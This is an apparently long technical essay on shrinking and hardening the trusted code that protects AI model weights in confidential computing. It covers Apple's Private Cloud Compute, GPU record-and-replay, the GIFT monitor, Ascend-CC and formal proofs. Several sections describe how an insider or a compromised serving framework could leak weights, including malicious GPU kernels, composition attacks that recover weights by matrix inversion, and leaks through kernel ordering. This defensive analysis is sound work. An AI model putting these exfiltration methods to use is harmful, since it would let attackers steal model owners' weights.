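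Audits of company procedures can help protect against insiders. They can test whether staff follow the rules for approving and installing software, but a reviewer can follow every rule and still miss a backdoor. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over its PCC provisioning system for the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The audited period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

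Defenders of the familiar stack can reply that every design has to trust some code with the weights. A developer can keep vLLM but move its web server, request parser and logging into separate processes, so that a flaw in one of them no longer exposes the weights directly. This is a real improvement and takes much less work than a rewrite. But the process that runs the model would still contain PyTorch and the CUDA libraries, which make up most of the code that reviewers struggle with.

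Another reply is that known attacks do not make the approach a failure. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog that supports confidential computing, warned in April that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that these attacks show there is now a boundary worth attacking and measuring. An administrator could copy the weights from an ordinary server, but with a hardened CVM would have to find a flaw or persuade someone to approve malicious code. A patient insider could still take the second route, and the enclave's millions of lines of code offer many places to hide the change.

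## Building a smaller stack for one purpose

A general serving stack is large partly because it supports many models, kinds of hardware and kinds of user. A developer that serves one family of models on one kind of GPU can leave much of it out. The smallest change is to remove unneeded programs from the CVM and keep the serving software. A larger change is to replace the operating system and serving software with versions written for that one purpose. The largest also replaces the software that controls the GPU. A research project for phones and small devices replaced that software with about 50 kilobytes of code.

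### Trimming the image

An enclave image is the package of files from which the CVM starts. Developers usually add their program to a ready-made base image, such as a small Linux system, so the enclave image also includes everything else in that base image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image instead, adding only the libraries the program needs, removing unnecessary dependencies and auditing the rest.

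NVIDIA has a reference design that does some of this. It runs containers, which package an application with its libraries, inside small CVMs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes the guest in the 1.0.0 release as "distroless", meaning it has no standard Linux distribution. The build scripts come from the open-source project Kata Containers. They first assemble a full Ubuntu system, compile NVIDIA's kernel modules and install NVIDIA's packages, then copy only the necessary files into a new file system.

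The resulting guest holds NVIDIA's driver modules, user-mode libraries and tools, an agent that starts containers, some attestation programs, and BusyBox, a bundle of basic command-line tools. It also has its own init program, NVRC, which the kernel starts first and which launches the other programs. NVRC, which NVIDIA wrote in Rust, sets up the GPU and then starts the container agent. If the setup fails, the machine powers off, according to NVIDIA's *NVRC*, so reviewers have no recovery code to check.

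The design document, *Micro VM Guest Execution Environment for Confidential Containers*, also describes how NVRC makes the main file system read-only and stops the kernel from loading more modules once the drivers are running. The document marks the trimmed file system and the signing of kernel modules as done. Several other protections, such as filters on system calls, have only an issue number beside them, so they may still be plans. An auditor should check whether the guest lacks a shell, as the document describes, because BusyBox normally includes one.

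Trimming removes tools an intruder would want, but it barely reduces the amount of code that can read the weights. The serving software arrives in a container, which brings back vLLM, PyTorch and the CUDA libraries once the server has a model to run. This is by design, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents the system as a way to run existing applications without rewriting them. It lists flaws in the application among the risks the system does not cover. The full Ubuntu system also stays in the TCB as part of the build.

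The choice of hardware can also shrink the TCB. Servers with several GPUs connect them through switches. On Hopper machines, a single CVM must take exclusive control of those switches, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic that crosses them. Kata Containers therefore counts the switches as outside the TCB on Blackwell.

### Apple's original Private Cloud Compute

Apple went further in the first version of PCC, which ran on its own chips. It built the operating system from a reduced version of the foundations of iOS and macOS, and wrote a new machine-learning stack in Swift, its programming language, to host its own model. The servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and nobody can switch on the developer mode that other Apple devices offer.

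Engineers normally need tools to find out why a server is malfunctioning, but the same tools can carry data out of it. General-purpose logging, for example, lets any part of the program write anything to the log. Apple left out general-purpose logging and allows only logs and metrics that it has specified and audited in advance. This may be the most useful part of the design for someone protecting weights, since a reviewer can start from a short list of permitted outputs instead of searching the whole codebase for ways to get data out. Apple has published the source code of the program that filters the logs. The permitted outputs still need careful review, because Selmanaj's attack used telemetry to get data out.

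Apple also limited the server to a fixed set of programs. All code must appear on a signed list that a separate security processor loads, and the server cannot extend the list or compile new code while running. Reviewing all the code on the list therefore covers everything the server can execute.

Apple uses Swift for the layers that control inference and dispatch requests. Swift is a memory-safe language, meaning it prevents common errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Apple does not say that it uses Swift for the operating system underneath.

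Apple describes its cuts by component, so it is hard to tell how much smaller the result is than 6 million lines. Outsiders must work mostly from binaries, though Apple promised to release the bootloader and the security processor's firmware unencrypted, which makes them easier to analyse. Apple's own reviewers can in principle read the source of everything from the boot code to the model server, which a developer that buys NVIDIA's GPUs cannot do. Apple gave up that advantage on the servers it moved to Google Cloud.

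### Replacing the GPU stack with a recording

Park and Lin (2022) argue in *GPUReplay* that GPU stacks are complex mainly because of graphics. A game produces an unpredictable stream of small GPU jobs, so the stack has to generate commands and allocate memory as the game runs. One 50-second game demo sent 32,000 jobs to the GPU. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, needs only 45 on a phone GPU, and they are the same for every picture. Park and Lin therefore run the full stack once, record what it sends to the GPU, and replay the recording with new input.

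Recording works as follows:

1. The developer adds about 700 to 1,000 lines of logging code to the open-source kernel-mode driver.
2. The developer runs the model on the full stack, with the GPU limited to one job at a time so that the order of events stays the same.
3. Just before each job starts, the recorder copies the regions of GPU memory that may hold commands or GPU kernels. It does not have to interpret them, so it can handle closed formats.
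4. The developer feeds in random data, and the recorder searches the memory copies for the same pattern. This reveals where the input belongs, and a similar search locates the output.
5. The recorder saves the run as a sequence of nine kinds of simple action, such as writing a value to a register or waiting for a signal from the GPU.

The target device needs only a small program, the replayer:

1. The replayer checks that the recording uses only permitted registers and memory, and calculates how much memory it will need.
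2. It resets the GPU and allocates the memory.
3. It copies the new input to the recorded address and carries out the actions in order, which includes loading the saved commands and GPU kernels.
4. It compares the GPU's responses with the recorded ones. If they differ in a way that matters, it resets the GPU and starts again.
5. It copies out the answer and resets the GPU so that the next program finds no leftover data.

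For Arm's Mali GPUs, the ordinary stack included a 500,000-line machine-learning library, a closed 48-megabyte runtime and a 45,000-line driver. The replayer that Park and Lin built for Arm's TEE had about 1,000 lines, but it ran on OP-TEE, a small operating system for TEEs. OP-TEE had 300,000 lines, all of which still had to be trusted. The 50-kilobyte figure, which excludes the recordings, is for a different version with about 4,000 lines that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 without an operating system.

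Replay worked for 33 implementations of neural networks. Park and Lin replayed six networks 2,000 times each on a Mali GPU, with random inputs and with other programs competing for the hardware, and the answers were always correct. Compared with the full stack, inference was on average 20% faster on the Mali GPU and 5% slower on the Raspberry Pi. Replay can be faster because the processor no longer has to prepare each job, but this advantage shrinks on large networks.

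The full stack is still in the TCB, but it now runs on the machine where the developer makes the recording. Park and Lin assume that machine is hard for attackers to compromise. That assumption is reasonable for a phone app but less so for an AI developer worried about insiders and states. The replayer can check that a recording stays within its allotted memory, but not that the recording's GPU kernels compute the right thing. A malicious kernel could copy a slice of the weights into the output buffer each time it runs, and the recording would still pass all the replayer's checks.

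But the machine that makes the recording doesn't need the real weights. In *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone*, Park and Lin (2021) run the full GPU stack on a cloud service and use the GPU in the phone. The service never receives the model's weights or the user's data. If an AI developer separated the work in the same way, an attacker who compromised the GPU stack could steal weights only by hiding something in the recording, which is a fixed file that reviewers could examine.

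### From phones to data-centre GPUs

Replay can require fewer sets of recordings in a data centre than across phones. A recording normally works only on the GPU model that produced it, and phone makers were using around 80 models when Park and Lin wrote. An AI developer may have thousands of identical GPUs and could make one set of recordings for all of them. By default, the firmware version must also match, so the developer would have to repeat or at least recheck the recordings after each update.

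The bigger obstacle is that a recording fixes the sizes of the GPU jobs and the memory they use, while both keep changing when a language model is served. An image network receives pictures of a fixed size and does the same work each time. With a language model, prompts vary in length, the length of an answer isn't known in advance, and a serving framework such as vLLM keeps adding requests to the batch and removing finished ones.

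Park and Lin handle networks with alternative branches by recording each branch separately and using ordinary code to choose between them. A developer could treat batch sizes and prompt lengths the same way. Ten batch sizes and 20 length limits, for example, would take 200 recordings, and the server would pad each batch to the next recorded size, which wastes GPU time. The enclave would also need a small serving framework to choose recordings and keep track of each user's memory.

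Running one job at a time slowed six neural networks on a phone GPU by 4% on average and 11% at worst. The slowdown could be larger for a model spread over several GPUs that have to exchange data during a calculation.

Park and Lin tested only GPUs that share a chip and memory with the processor. They expect replay to work on separate GPU cards too, but warn of more complex interactions, less predictable behaviour and larger memory copies. In confidential computing, the CVM and the GPU also negotiate new encryption keys for each session, so a recording of encrypted traffic would not work in a later session. A replayer for NVIDIA's GPUs would therefore have to contain the code that negotiates keys and encrypts commands. Replay may still be possible there, but the replayer would probably need more than 1,000 lines of code.

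### What stays closed

A less radical option is a purpose-built inference engine, a runtime that loads one family of models and calls GPU kernels directly, without PyTorch or Python. The libraries in Park and Lin's tests give a rough idea of how small such software can be. ncnn, a library for phones, had 223,000 lines of code, and DeepCL, which Park and Lin used to train a small network, had 18,000. An engine for large language models would also need batching and support for several GPUs.

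By Shi and colleagues' figures, replacing vLLM and its dependencies with a new engine could remove at most 3.6 million lines of code, minus the lines in the new engine itself. The kernel-mode driver and the minimal Linux kernel, 2.4 million lines together, would remain.

The closed code is harder to remove. An engine with its own GPU kernels can do without CUDA's math libraries, but it still needs NVIDIA's user-mode driver to load those kernels and move the weights. Removing that driver would require writing an independent replacement. The open-source driver nouveau, at 209,000 lines in an older count, suggests that such a driver can be much smaller than NVIDIA's, but a new one would also have to support the confidential mode, which is sparsely documented.

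| Approach | Main code removed from the enclave | Closed code that remains with NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed image | Unneeded tools and services | CUDA libraries and runtime, user-mode driver, GPU firmware |
| Purpose-built engine with its own GPU kernels | vLLM, Transformers, PyTorch, Python, CUDA's mathematical libraries | User-mode driver, GPU firmware, possibly the CUDA runtime |
| Purpose-built engine and independent driver | CUDA and NVIDIA's drivers as well | GPU firmware |
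| Record and replay | Nearly all of the GPU stack | GPU firmware, and any closed GPU kernels saved in the recordings |

The firmware stays in every row, however much a developer shrinks the software that runs on the processor.

### Does less code mean fewer ways to steal weights?

The usual argument for small systems is that less code tends to contain fewer bugs. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines. At those rates, a stack of 6 million lines would have between 3,000 and 36,000 faults, and one of 100,000 lines would have between 50 and 600. Most faults are useless to a thief, but even 50 is a lot because a thief may need only one.

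To measure the benefit with real flaws, Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a system built on a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and networking to separate, isolated programs. They used seL4, a microkernel with about 9,000 lines of code, as their model. Two of the researchers judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112 of the flaws.

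The design would have eliminated 33 of these flaws, or 29%. A kernel also proven correct, as seL4 is, would have eliminated another 12. A further 19 could only have interrupted a service. Another 43 could still have exposed or altered data handled by one service, but would no longer have given an attacker control of the whole machine. Only 5 would have remained critical, so Biggs and colleagues report that 96% would have been less than critical.

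That figure is too optimistic for a server that holds weights. If an attacker breaks into the service that handles the weights, it hardly matters that the rest of the machine is safe. A better figure is the 64 flaws, or 57%, that would disappear or could only interrupt a service. Even this is a judgement about a hypothetical system, made by a team that includes one of seL4's creators. On the other hand, the study counted a hijacked display as a serious harm. An inference server doesn't need a display, so some of the 43 might not matter there.

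The hypothetical system was also supposed to do everything Linux does, so it would not necessarily have contained less code overall, but each application had to trust less of it. An inference server gets part of this benefit by parsing in a separate process, as Apple does. Isolating the GPU driver helps much less, because the driver has to handle the weights wherever it runs. Leaving out code also helps. One of the 33 eliminated flaws was in a Linux driver for a type of wireless accessory, which a minimal kernel would not include.

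Flaws found in small enclaves are evidence against relying on small size for security. *A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eight open-source runtimes meant to protect a program inside a TEE from the hostile software around it. The paper examined only the code that handles data crossing the boundary and found 35 flaws, with new ones in every runtime.

| Runtime | Design | New flaws |
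|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX-SDK | Toolkit for writing enclaves in C and C++ | 2 |
| Fortanix Rust-EDP | Toolkit for writing enclaves in Rust | 2 |
| Keystone | Research framework for RISC-V processors | 3 |
| Microsoft Open Enclave | Toolkit meant to work with several TEEs | 5 |
| Google Asylo | Layer on top of Intel's toolkit | 5 |
| Sancus | Small library for a 16-bit embedded processor | 5 |
| SGX-LKL | Runs unmodified Linux programs, using Linux kernel code | 6 |
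| Graphene-SGX | Runs unmodified Linux programs | 7 |

The two runtimes that accept ordinary Linux programs had the most flaws, which fits the idea that runtimes that do more give attackers more ways in. But Sancus, with its small library for a tiny processor, had as many as Microsoft's toolkit. Eight projects are too few to confirm or rule out that idea, and some of the counts overlap because Asylo inherits flaws from the Intel toolkit beneath it. The researchers went on to find more flaws, and a later talk by Van Bulck and Alder, *Ramming Enclave Gates*, put the total at over 40.

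Many of these flaws would not occur in a CVM. Seven of the eight runtimes were for TEEs in which the enclave shares an address space with untrusted code, so careless enclave code can mix up its own memory and the attacker's. A CVM's boundary code instead handles virtual devices, network messages and commands from the host. Whoever writes a small runtime for a CVM has to get that code right, and will probably have less practice at it than Linux's maintainers.

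### Interface, language and rate of change

Two stacks with the same amount of code can differ greatly in how much an outside attacker can do. Park and Lin's replayer offers a few functions, which prepare the GPU, load a recording and run it. NVIDIA's trimmed guest still contains an agent that starts containers on command from the untrusted host. The owner therefore has to write a policy specifying which commands the agent may accept, and a reviewer has to check both the policy and the agent. Removing one command that the host can send may improve security more than deleting thousands of lines of code that the host can never reach.

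Memory safety helps prevent accidental flaws, particularly in code that parses data from the host, but it is not a complete defence even there. Van Bulck and colleagues found two flaws in the Rust runtime, though one could leak information only indirectly, and their report led to a security patch in the Rust compiler. Memory safety does little against a backdoor, since an engineer could use memory-safe Rust to write a debugging command that reads the model's weights. Writing the runtime in Rust or Swift also doesn't make the GPU driver it calls memory-safe.

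How often the code changes may matter as much as its length, because every release needs another review. Suppose reviewers have approved a 100,000-line runtime, and its programmers rewrite half of it every month. The reviewers would read 600,000 changed lines over the next year. With a million-line stack that changes by 2% a month, they would read 240,000.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping changes rare by making the enclave program a generic loader that receives the model's architecture and weights as data, so the owner can use the same program for many models. This conflicts to some extent with writing software for one model, because a loader general enough to accept next year's architecture needs code that this year's doesn't use. The owner also cannot control every change, since Kata Containers releases a new version every month and NVIDIA updates its drivers and firmware on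 its own schedule. An owner who skips an update to avoid another review may be left running software with a flaw that attackers already know about.

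## Moving the serving software outside the trusted boundary

A serving framework such as vLLM mostly makes scheduling decisions. It chooses which requests to batch, which block of GPU memory to use for each conversation and which GPU kernel to run next. It can do nearly all of this without reading the prompts or the weights. A developer can therefore move the framework outside the trusted boundary and give it only encrypted data. Inside the boundary, a small program called a monitor holds the keys, controls the GPU and checks each request the framework makes.

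Running vLLM outside the CVM would also let the developer update it without another review of the trusted code, as long as the new version doesn't need new GPU kernels. vLLM changes constantly, with about 7,500 commits (recorded changes to the code) in a single year, according to Shi and colleagues.

### Earlier designs

The first step was to stop trusting the GPU driver. The driver normally assigns GPU memory to each program and records the assignments in page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A hostile driver can therefore give an attacker's program access to a victim's memory.

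*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the rest of the computer. The driver would still choose where data goes, but only the command processor could update the page tables. It would record the owner of each page of memory, block anyone else from mapping that page, and wipe it before reuse. The application would encrypt its commands with a key it shares with the command processor, so the driver could not forge them.

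Graviton removes the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) from the TCB. The application and the GPU runtime stay in a TEE on the CPU, so PyTorch would still be trusted with the weights. Volos and colleagues give no line count. No GPU had the features Graviton needs, so they emulated them on an NVIDIA Titan card and modelled the speed of a hardware encryption engine. They estimated slowdowns of 17% and 33% for two small neural networks and 26% for a program that prices financial options.

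*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a later design that works on existing GPUs by checking each GPU kernel before it runs. Its validator reads the compiled GPU kernel and tries to prove that it only uses memory it is allowed to use. This is often easy because GPU kernels tend to follow regular patterns. Suppose 32,768 threads each write one four-byte number, and thread *t* writes to the address *base* + 4*t*. The last thread starts writing at *base* + 131,068, so the validator only has to check that the whole range lies in permitted memory. If an address depends on data that the GPU kernel reads while running, the developer has to add a check to the GPU kernel.

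Honeycomb's TCB is a little over 82,000 lines, more than 50,000 of which belong to the runtime of the Rust programming language. Mai and colleagues compare this with about 1.5 million lines for Linux and its AMD graphics driver. They tested 23 programs on an AMD graphics card. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on the ordinary stack, and the two language models were at most 2% slower. They also found five security bugs in AMD's driver.

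Those 82,000 lines don't include the application, which still handles its own data unencrypted. The validator also checks only where a GPU kernel reads and writes, not what it copies, so a GPU kernel that copied weights into the same application's output buffer would pass.

In *CAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues went further on Arm devices, where the GPU shares memory with the processor. They observed that GPU software can allocate memory and schedule tasks without access to sensitive data, so they had untrusted software prepare placeholder tasks and a monitor swap in the real data just before the GPU runs them. This took 1,301 lines of new code and slowed the test programs by 2.45% on average. Shi and colleagues apply much the same idea to the serving framework.

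### How GIFT keeps track of data

In August 2026, Shi and colleagues published GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), a system for keeping users' data separate on a shared server. They assume that an attacker may fully control the serving framework. The basic version trusts the operating system and hypervisor. GIFT-CC trusts neither, and runs the monitor in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with exclusive control of the GPU.

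When the server starts, the monitor loads the weights into GPU memory and labels them "parameter". It also stores an encryption key for each user and registers the GPU kernels that the models need. It will not launch any other kernels.

The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, adds a random number to each, and encrypts each one separately with the user's key. The random numbers keep repeated words from producing repeated ciphertext. Encrypting the tokens separately lets vLLM split a prompt or append new tokens without reading any of them.

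The monitor records which user owns the data in each stretch of GPU memory. One user's data is usually stored together, so a single record can cover a whole row of a matrix. The monitor does not allow reads of memory that has no record, which protects data left over from earlier requests.

Each GPU kernel also needs a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs. Developers prepare these rules in advance:

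1. A developer reads the source code of the GPU kernel and draws a graph of which inputs can affect which outputs.
2. With the help of scripts, the developer translates the GPU kernel into ordinary C++.
3. A tool called KLEE checks the translation against the graph by symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual values, so that one run can cover many inputs. The check fails if data flows anywhere that the graph doesn't show.
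4. The developer turns the graph into a short routine that the monitor runs before each launch.

Suppose Alice and Bob have sent prompts that vLLM puts in the same batch. The next GPU kernel takes a matrix with one row for each user, adds a list of learned numbers called a bias to each row, and replaces negative results with zero. The launch goes like this:

1. vLLM asks the monitor to launch the GPU kernel and supplies the addresses of the matrix, the bias and the output.
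2. The monitor checks that the GPU kernel is registered, that the matrix and bias have the expected shapes, and that the output doesn't overlap with memory it shouldn't touch.
3. It checks that the bias has the "parameter" label.
4. It looks up who owns each input row and records the same owner for the matching output row.
5. It launches the GPU kernel.

If vLLM requests the results, the monitor waits for the GPU to finish. It then encrypts Alice's row with Alice's key and Bob's row with Bob's key, and vLLM receives only the ciphertext.

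The check takes little computation because it works on whole rows. Tracking every instruction in this GPU kernel would take seven operations for each number in the matrix, or 2.24 million for 64 rows of 5,000 numbers. The rule takes two operations for each row and one for the bias, or 129 in total. The CPU can also do this work while the GPU is running earlier kernels.

GIFT would also stop the attack in which a compromised vLLM greeted Bob as Alice. The monitor would refuse any launch that would combine Bob's row with a block of memory belonging to Alice. If the attacker lied about who sent a prompt, the monitor would try the wrong key and decryption would fail.

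Timing creates another risk because GPUs can work through several queues at once. One GPU kernel could overwrite Alice's data with Bob's while another is reading it, and the record would still list Alice as the owner of the result. The monitor therefore tracks the last GPU kernels to read and write each piece of memory, and refuses launches that could conflict.

### What the prototype costs in speed

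The monitor has about 5,600 lines of Rust and offers the framework 32 functions, mostly for launching GPU kernels and for allocating and copying memory. Shi and colleagues changed fewer than 120 lines in each of two frameworks, vLLM and DistServe. Their library of rules covers 29 families of GPU kernels, which is enough for models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

They tested GIFT-CC on a single H100. The largest losses in throughput were:

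| Test | Compared with an unprotected server | Compared with the whole framework inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| With speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which requires more traffic between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts that traffic and accounts for most of the 10.7% overhead. A developer that already accepts the overhead of a CVM would therefore lose only about 2% more performance by moving the framework out of it.

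These results may not carry over to the largest models. Shi and colleagues had only one H100, so they could not run their models of 66 and 72 billion parameters in confidential mode. They ran them instead on a server with eight A800s, which don't support that mode, and the basic version of GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1%.

Some of the speed comes from giving the monitor more to do. When GPU memory runs out, a framework moves some users' stored data to the CPU's memory. If the monitor had to encrypt all of this data for the framework to store, throughput would fall by 11%. Shi and colleagues cut this loss to 1.9% by letting the monitor keep the data in its own protected memory. Another addition, a copy of the tables that show where each user's data is stored, raised throughput by 50%. Both additions are worthwhile, but they give reviewers more code to check.

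### What the 5,600 lines leave out

The monitor is only about 0.2% of the code in GIFT-CC's TCB that outsiders can read. The guest operating system it runs on and the NVIDIA software it uses to control the GPU must still be trusted.

| Trusted part | Lines | What makes it hard to review |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 5,600 | Little, since a small team could read all of it |
| Minimal guest Linux kernel | 1 million | Length, and input from a hostile host |
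| CUDA driver | 1.4 million | Length, and complex dealings with the GPU |
| CUDA runtime | Unknown | Closed source |
| Registered GPU kernels | Not counted | Each family needs its own rule, and some source code may be unavailable |
| GPU firmware | Not counted | Closed source |

The readable part of the TCB is therefore about 2.4 million lines, consisting of the driver and guest kernel, which a purpose-built engine would also leave in the TCB. GIFT-CC's advantage over such an engine is that the developer can keep using vLLM.

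Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining TCB isn't minimal. They argue that it is still fairly secure, because the framework can reach it through only 32 functions and the CUDA software changes slowly. The first argument holds for the framework, but the host can still reach the guest Linux kernel through virtual devices, even though Shi and colleagues leave out vulnerable drivers. An auditor who studied only the 32 functions would miss this route.

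GIFT-CC also trusts the firmware on the GPU's security processors, whose functions are largely undocumented, as Gu and colleagues point out.

GIFT's rules are supposed to make GPU kernels safe, but they depend on the analysis behind them. KLEE checks a partly hand-made C++ translation of the source code, while the GPU runs a compiled version of the original. A translation mistake or a compromised compiler could therefore hide a flow of data. Honeycomb's validator avoids both problems by checking the compiled GPU kernel directly, although it checks a simpler property.

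Source code isn't always available either. Without it, developers must infer a rule by running the GPU kernel on sample inputs and observing the outputs. Shi and colleagues say this "may sacrifice soundness", meaning that the rule could miss a real flow of data. Sampling is especially weak against a backdoor that responds only to a rare input. Relying on samples is therefore a serious limitation for the GPU kernels in NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA libraries.

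Writing the rules also takes skilled work. Shi and colleagues describe it as a one-time effort for each GPU kernel, and developers can share rules between models and frameworks. But no existing tool fully automates the work, so if vLLM's developers release a faster GPU kernel, someone has to draw its graph, translate it and write its rule before a protected server can use it.

GIFT also assumes that the framework never needs to change the content of users' data. Any feature that changes or reads that content would have to move into the monitor. For example, a company that scans prompts for misuse would have to do so inside the trusted boundary, and the scanner could easily be larger than the monitor.

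### Whether the rules would stop weight theft

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to protect users' data, and their threat model doesn't cover theft of the weights. The design still makes theft harder, because the monitor loads the weights and vLLM never has them in its own memory. An attacker who takes over vLLM can't simply read them there.

The obvious next move is to ask the monitor for a copy of the memory that holds the weights. The monitor encrypts everything it releases with the owner's key, but the owner here is "parameter", which is not a user and presumably has no key. Shi and colleagues do not say how the monitor handles such a request, though a rule refusing it would be easy to add.

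Stopping an attacker from getting the weights indirectly is much harder. When a GPU kernel combines weights with Alice's data, the monitor records the result as Alice's. It has to, because every answer is computed from both the user's prompt and the model's weights. But an attacker who controls vLLM and also has an ordinary user account can request calculations that mix the weights with their own data, and the monitor will encrypt the results with a key the attacker has.

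Some of those results would reveal the weights exactly, because multiplying a row that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere by a weight matrix gives one row of that matrix. Blocking suspicious-looking rows wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could also recover the weights from ordinary-looking ones. If the attacker's inputs form a matrix *X* and the weights a matrix *W*, the results are *Y* = *XW*, and when *X* is square and has an inverse, *W* = *X*⁻¹*Y*. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows, the attacker would need 5,000 independent input rows, about as many as one long prompt produces. Rounding errors would make the copy slightly inexact.

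None of this breaks a rule against mixing users' data, since the only user is the attacker. Shi and colleagues did not test such an attack, and the monitor's checks on addresses and shapes might block some versions of it. But GIFT's rules were written for a different purpose, and a developer should not count on them to stop weights from leaking.

A monitor meant to protect weights could release only finished tokens. If the weights were the only secret, it could also skip per-user encryption and let vLLM handle prompts as plain text. But vLLM could still leak information about the weights by changing the order of the calculations. For example, it could run the GPU kernel that normally picks the next token on an intermediate result, and the resulting token would carry a little information about the weights. Many such tokens could reveal a lot. The monitor would therefore have to control the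 sequence of GPU kernels as well as each launch.

### Approving whole sequences

For this situation, the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires an AI accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) to verify a signature on all the code it runs, including operator binaries. These are compiled programs for single operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The accelerator must also control access to its own memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override those controls.

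Signatures alone would not stop the attack on GIFT described above, because every GPU kernel in it is legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the accelerator accept only approved sequences of operations, or that the developer limit it to a few large GPU kernels verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

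Their example of the first remedy comes from Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, who modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator for AI. Their design trusts the accelerator and nothing on the host, not even a CVM. One of the threats they list is a host that copies part of the model's weights into the results. The design deals with it as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operator binaries. The owner also computes a tag over the binaries in their intended order, using a key shared only with the accelerator.
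2. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and draws up a list of operations, each pointing to one of the binaries.
3. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the user's data and the list.
4. The firmware checks that the binaries are unaltered and in the approved order. If they aren't, it stops.
5. The accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the operations. It encrypts the answer with the user's key before letting the host read it.

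The order of steps 3 and 5 matters because it keeps the weights from ever being unencrypted in memory the host can read. The firmware also blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise take a snapshot of the accelerator's memory.

Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown that was generally under 0.1% for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model, slowed by 16% on very short prompts and by 0.91% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens. All the tests used one accelerator and handled one request at a time. A busy server handles many requests together and keeps changing the batch, so its owner might have to approve a large set of sequences.

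Trusting only the accelerator still means trusting software. A processor inside the Ascend chip boots a minimal Linux kernel, and the firmware also includes a memory manager, part of the task scheduler and the encryption code. Dhar and colleagues give no line count for any of this. Their design removes PyTorch, the host's operating system and the main driver from the TCB, but an auditor would still have to review the operating system on the chip.

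The firmware's sequence check covers which binaries run and in what order, but the host's software fills in the addresses of the data that each operation uses. Separate rules stop the host from copying out memory that contains the model. A reviewer would still need to confirm that the host cannot point an approved operation at the weights when that operation is supposed to read the user's data.

Buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs can't adopt this design on their own, because NVIDIA controls the firmware. Dhar and colleagues worked with Huawei and could change the firmware of its chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so AI developers need to tell chip makers what they require while new chips are still being designed.

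The second remedy, fusing GPU kernels, doesn't depend on the chip maker. A fused GPU kernel performs several operations in one launch and can do so without exposing the intermediate results. If a server had one GPU kernel from each of GIFT's 29 families, the framework could arrange five launches in 29⁵ ways, or about 20.5 million, before counting its choice of addresses. With three fused GPU kernels, it could arrange them in 243 ways. If a single fused GPU kernel did all the work from the prompt to the next token, the framework would have nothing to rearrange.

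Larger GPU kernels are harder to write and verify, and Thiergart and colleagues expect this approach to be more complex for the organisation that adopts it. Models spread over several GPUs are particularly difficult because the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results during a calculation. Those exchanges would need their own protection, or an attacker could intervene there too.

Neither remedy prevents information about the model from leaving through its outputs. Dhar and colleagues leave out attacks in which a user learns about a model by sending it many queries, and the SL5 draft separately limits how much data can leave the area where the weights are kept.

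## Using proofs and output limits instead of reading everything

A small team can't carefully read all the code that must be trusted, however the developer arranges the serving stack. Two methods reduce the need to read it. With formal verification, people read the specification, and a machine-checked proof shows that the code meets it. With an output limit, simple hardware restricts how fast data can leave, so even malicious code would need months or years to send out a large model.

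### Reading the specification instead of the code

A specification is a precise statement about every possible run of a program. For a program that parses prompts, it might require that no prompt can make the program read memory outside that prompt. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every prompt, whereas testers can try only some. The proof therefore rules out a backdoor triggered by a secret input, as long as what the backdoor does would violate the specification.

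The work has three parts:

1. People write the specification in a language with exact meaning. They also need a model of the machine, which describes what each instruction does.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, which is often far longer than the program.
3. A program called a proof checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

*Keel* (2026), which presents a proof checker for the Linux kernel, notes that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker can therefore be a small program. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI. A language model may produce nonsense, but the checker will reject it and the model has to try again. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean, says users need to trust only its small core. Other programmers have written independent versions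 of that core, so people can check the same proof with several different programs.

A recent result in mathematics shows how far this can go. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, almost three times the readable code in a GPU serving stack, but nobody had to read it in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computer checks that Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed it.

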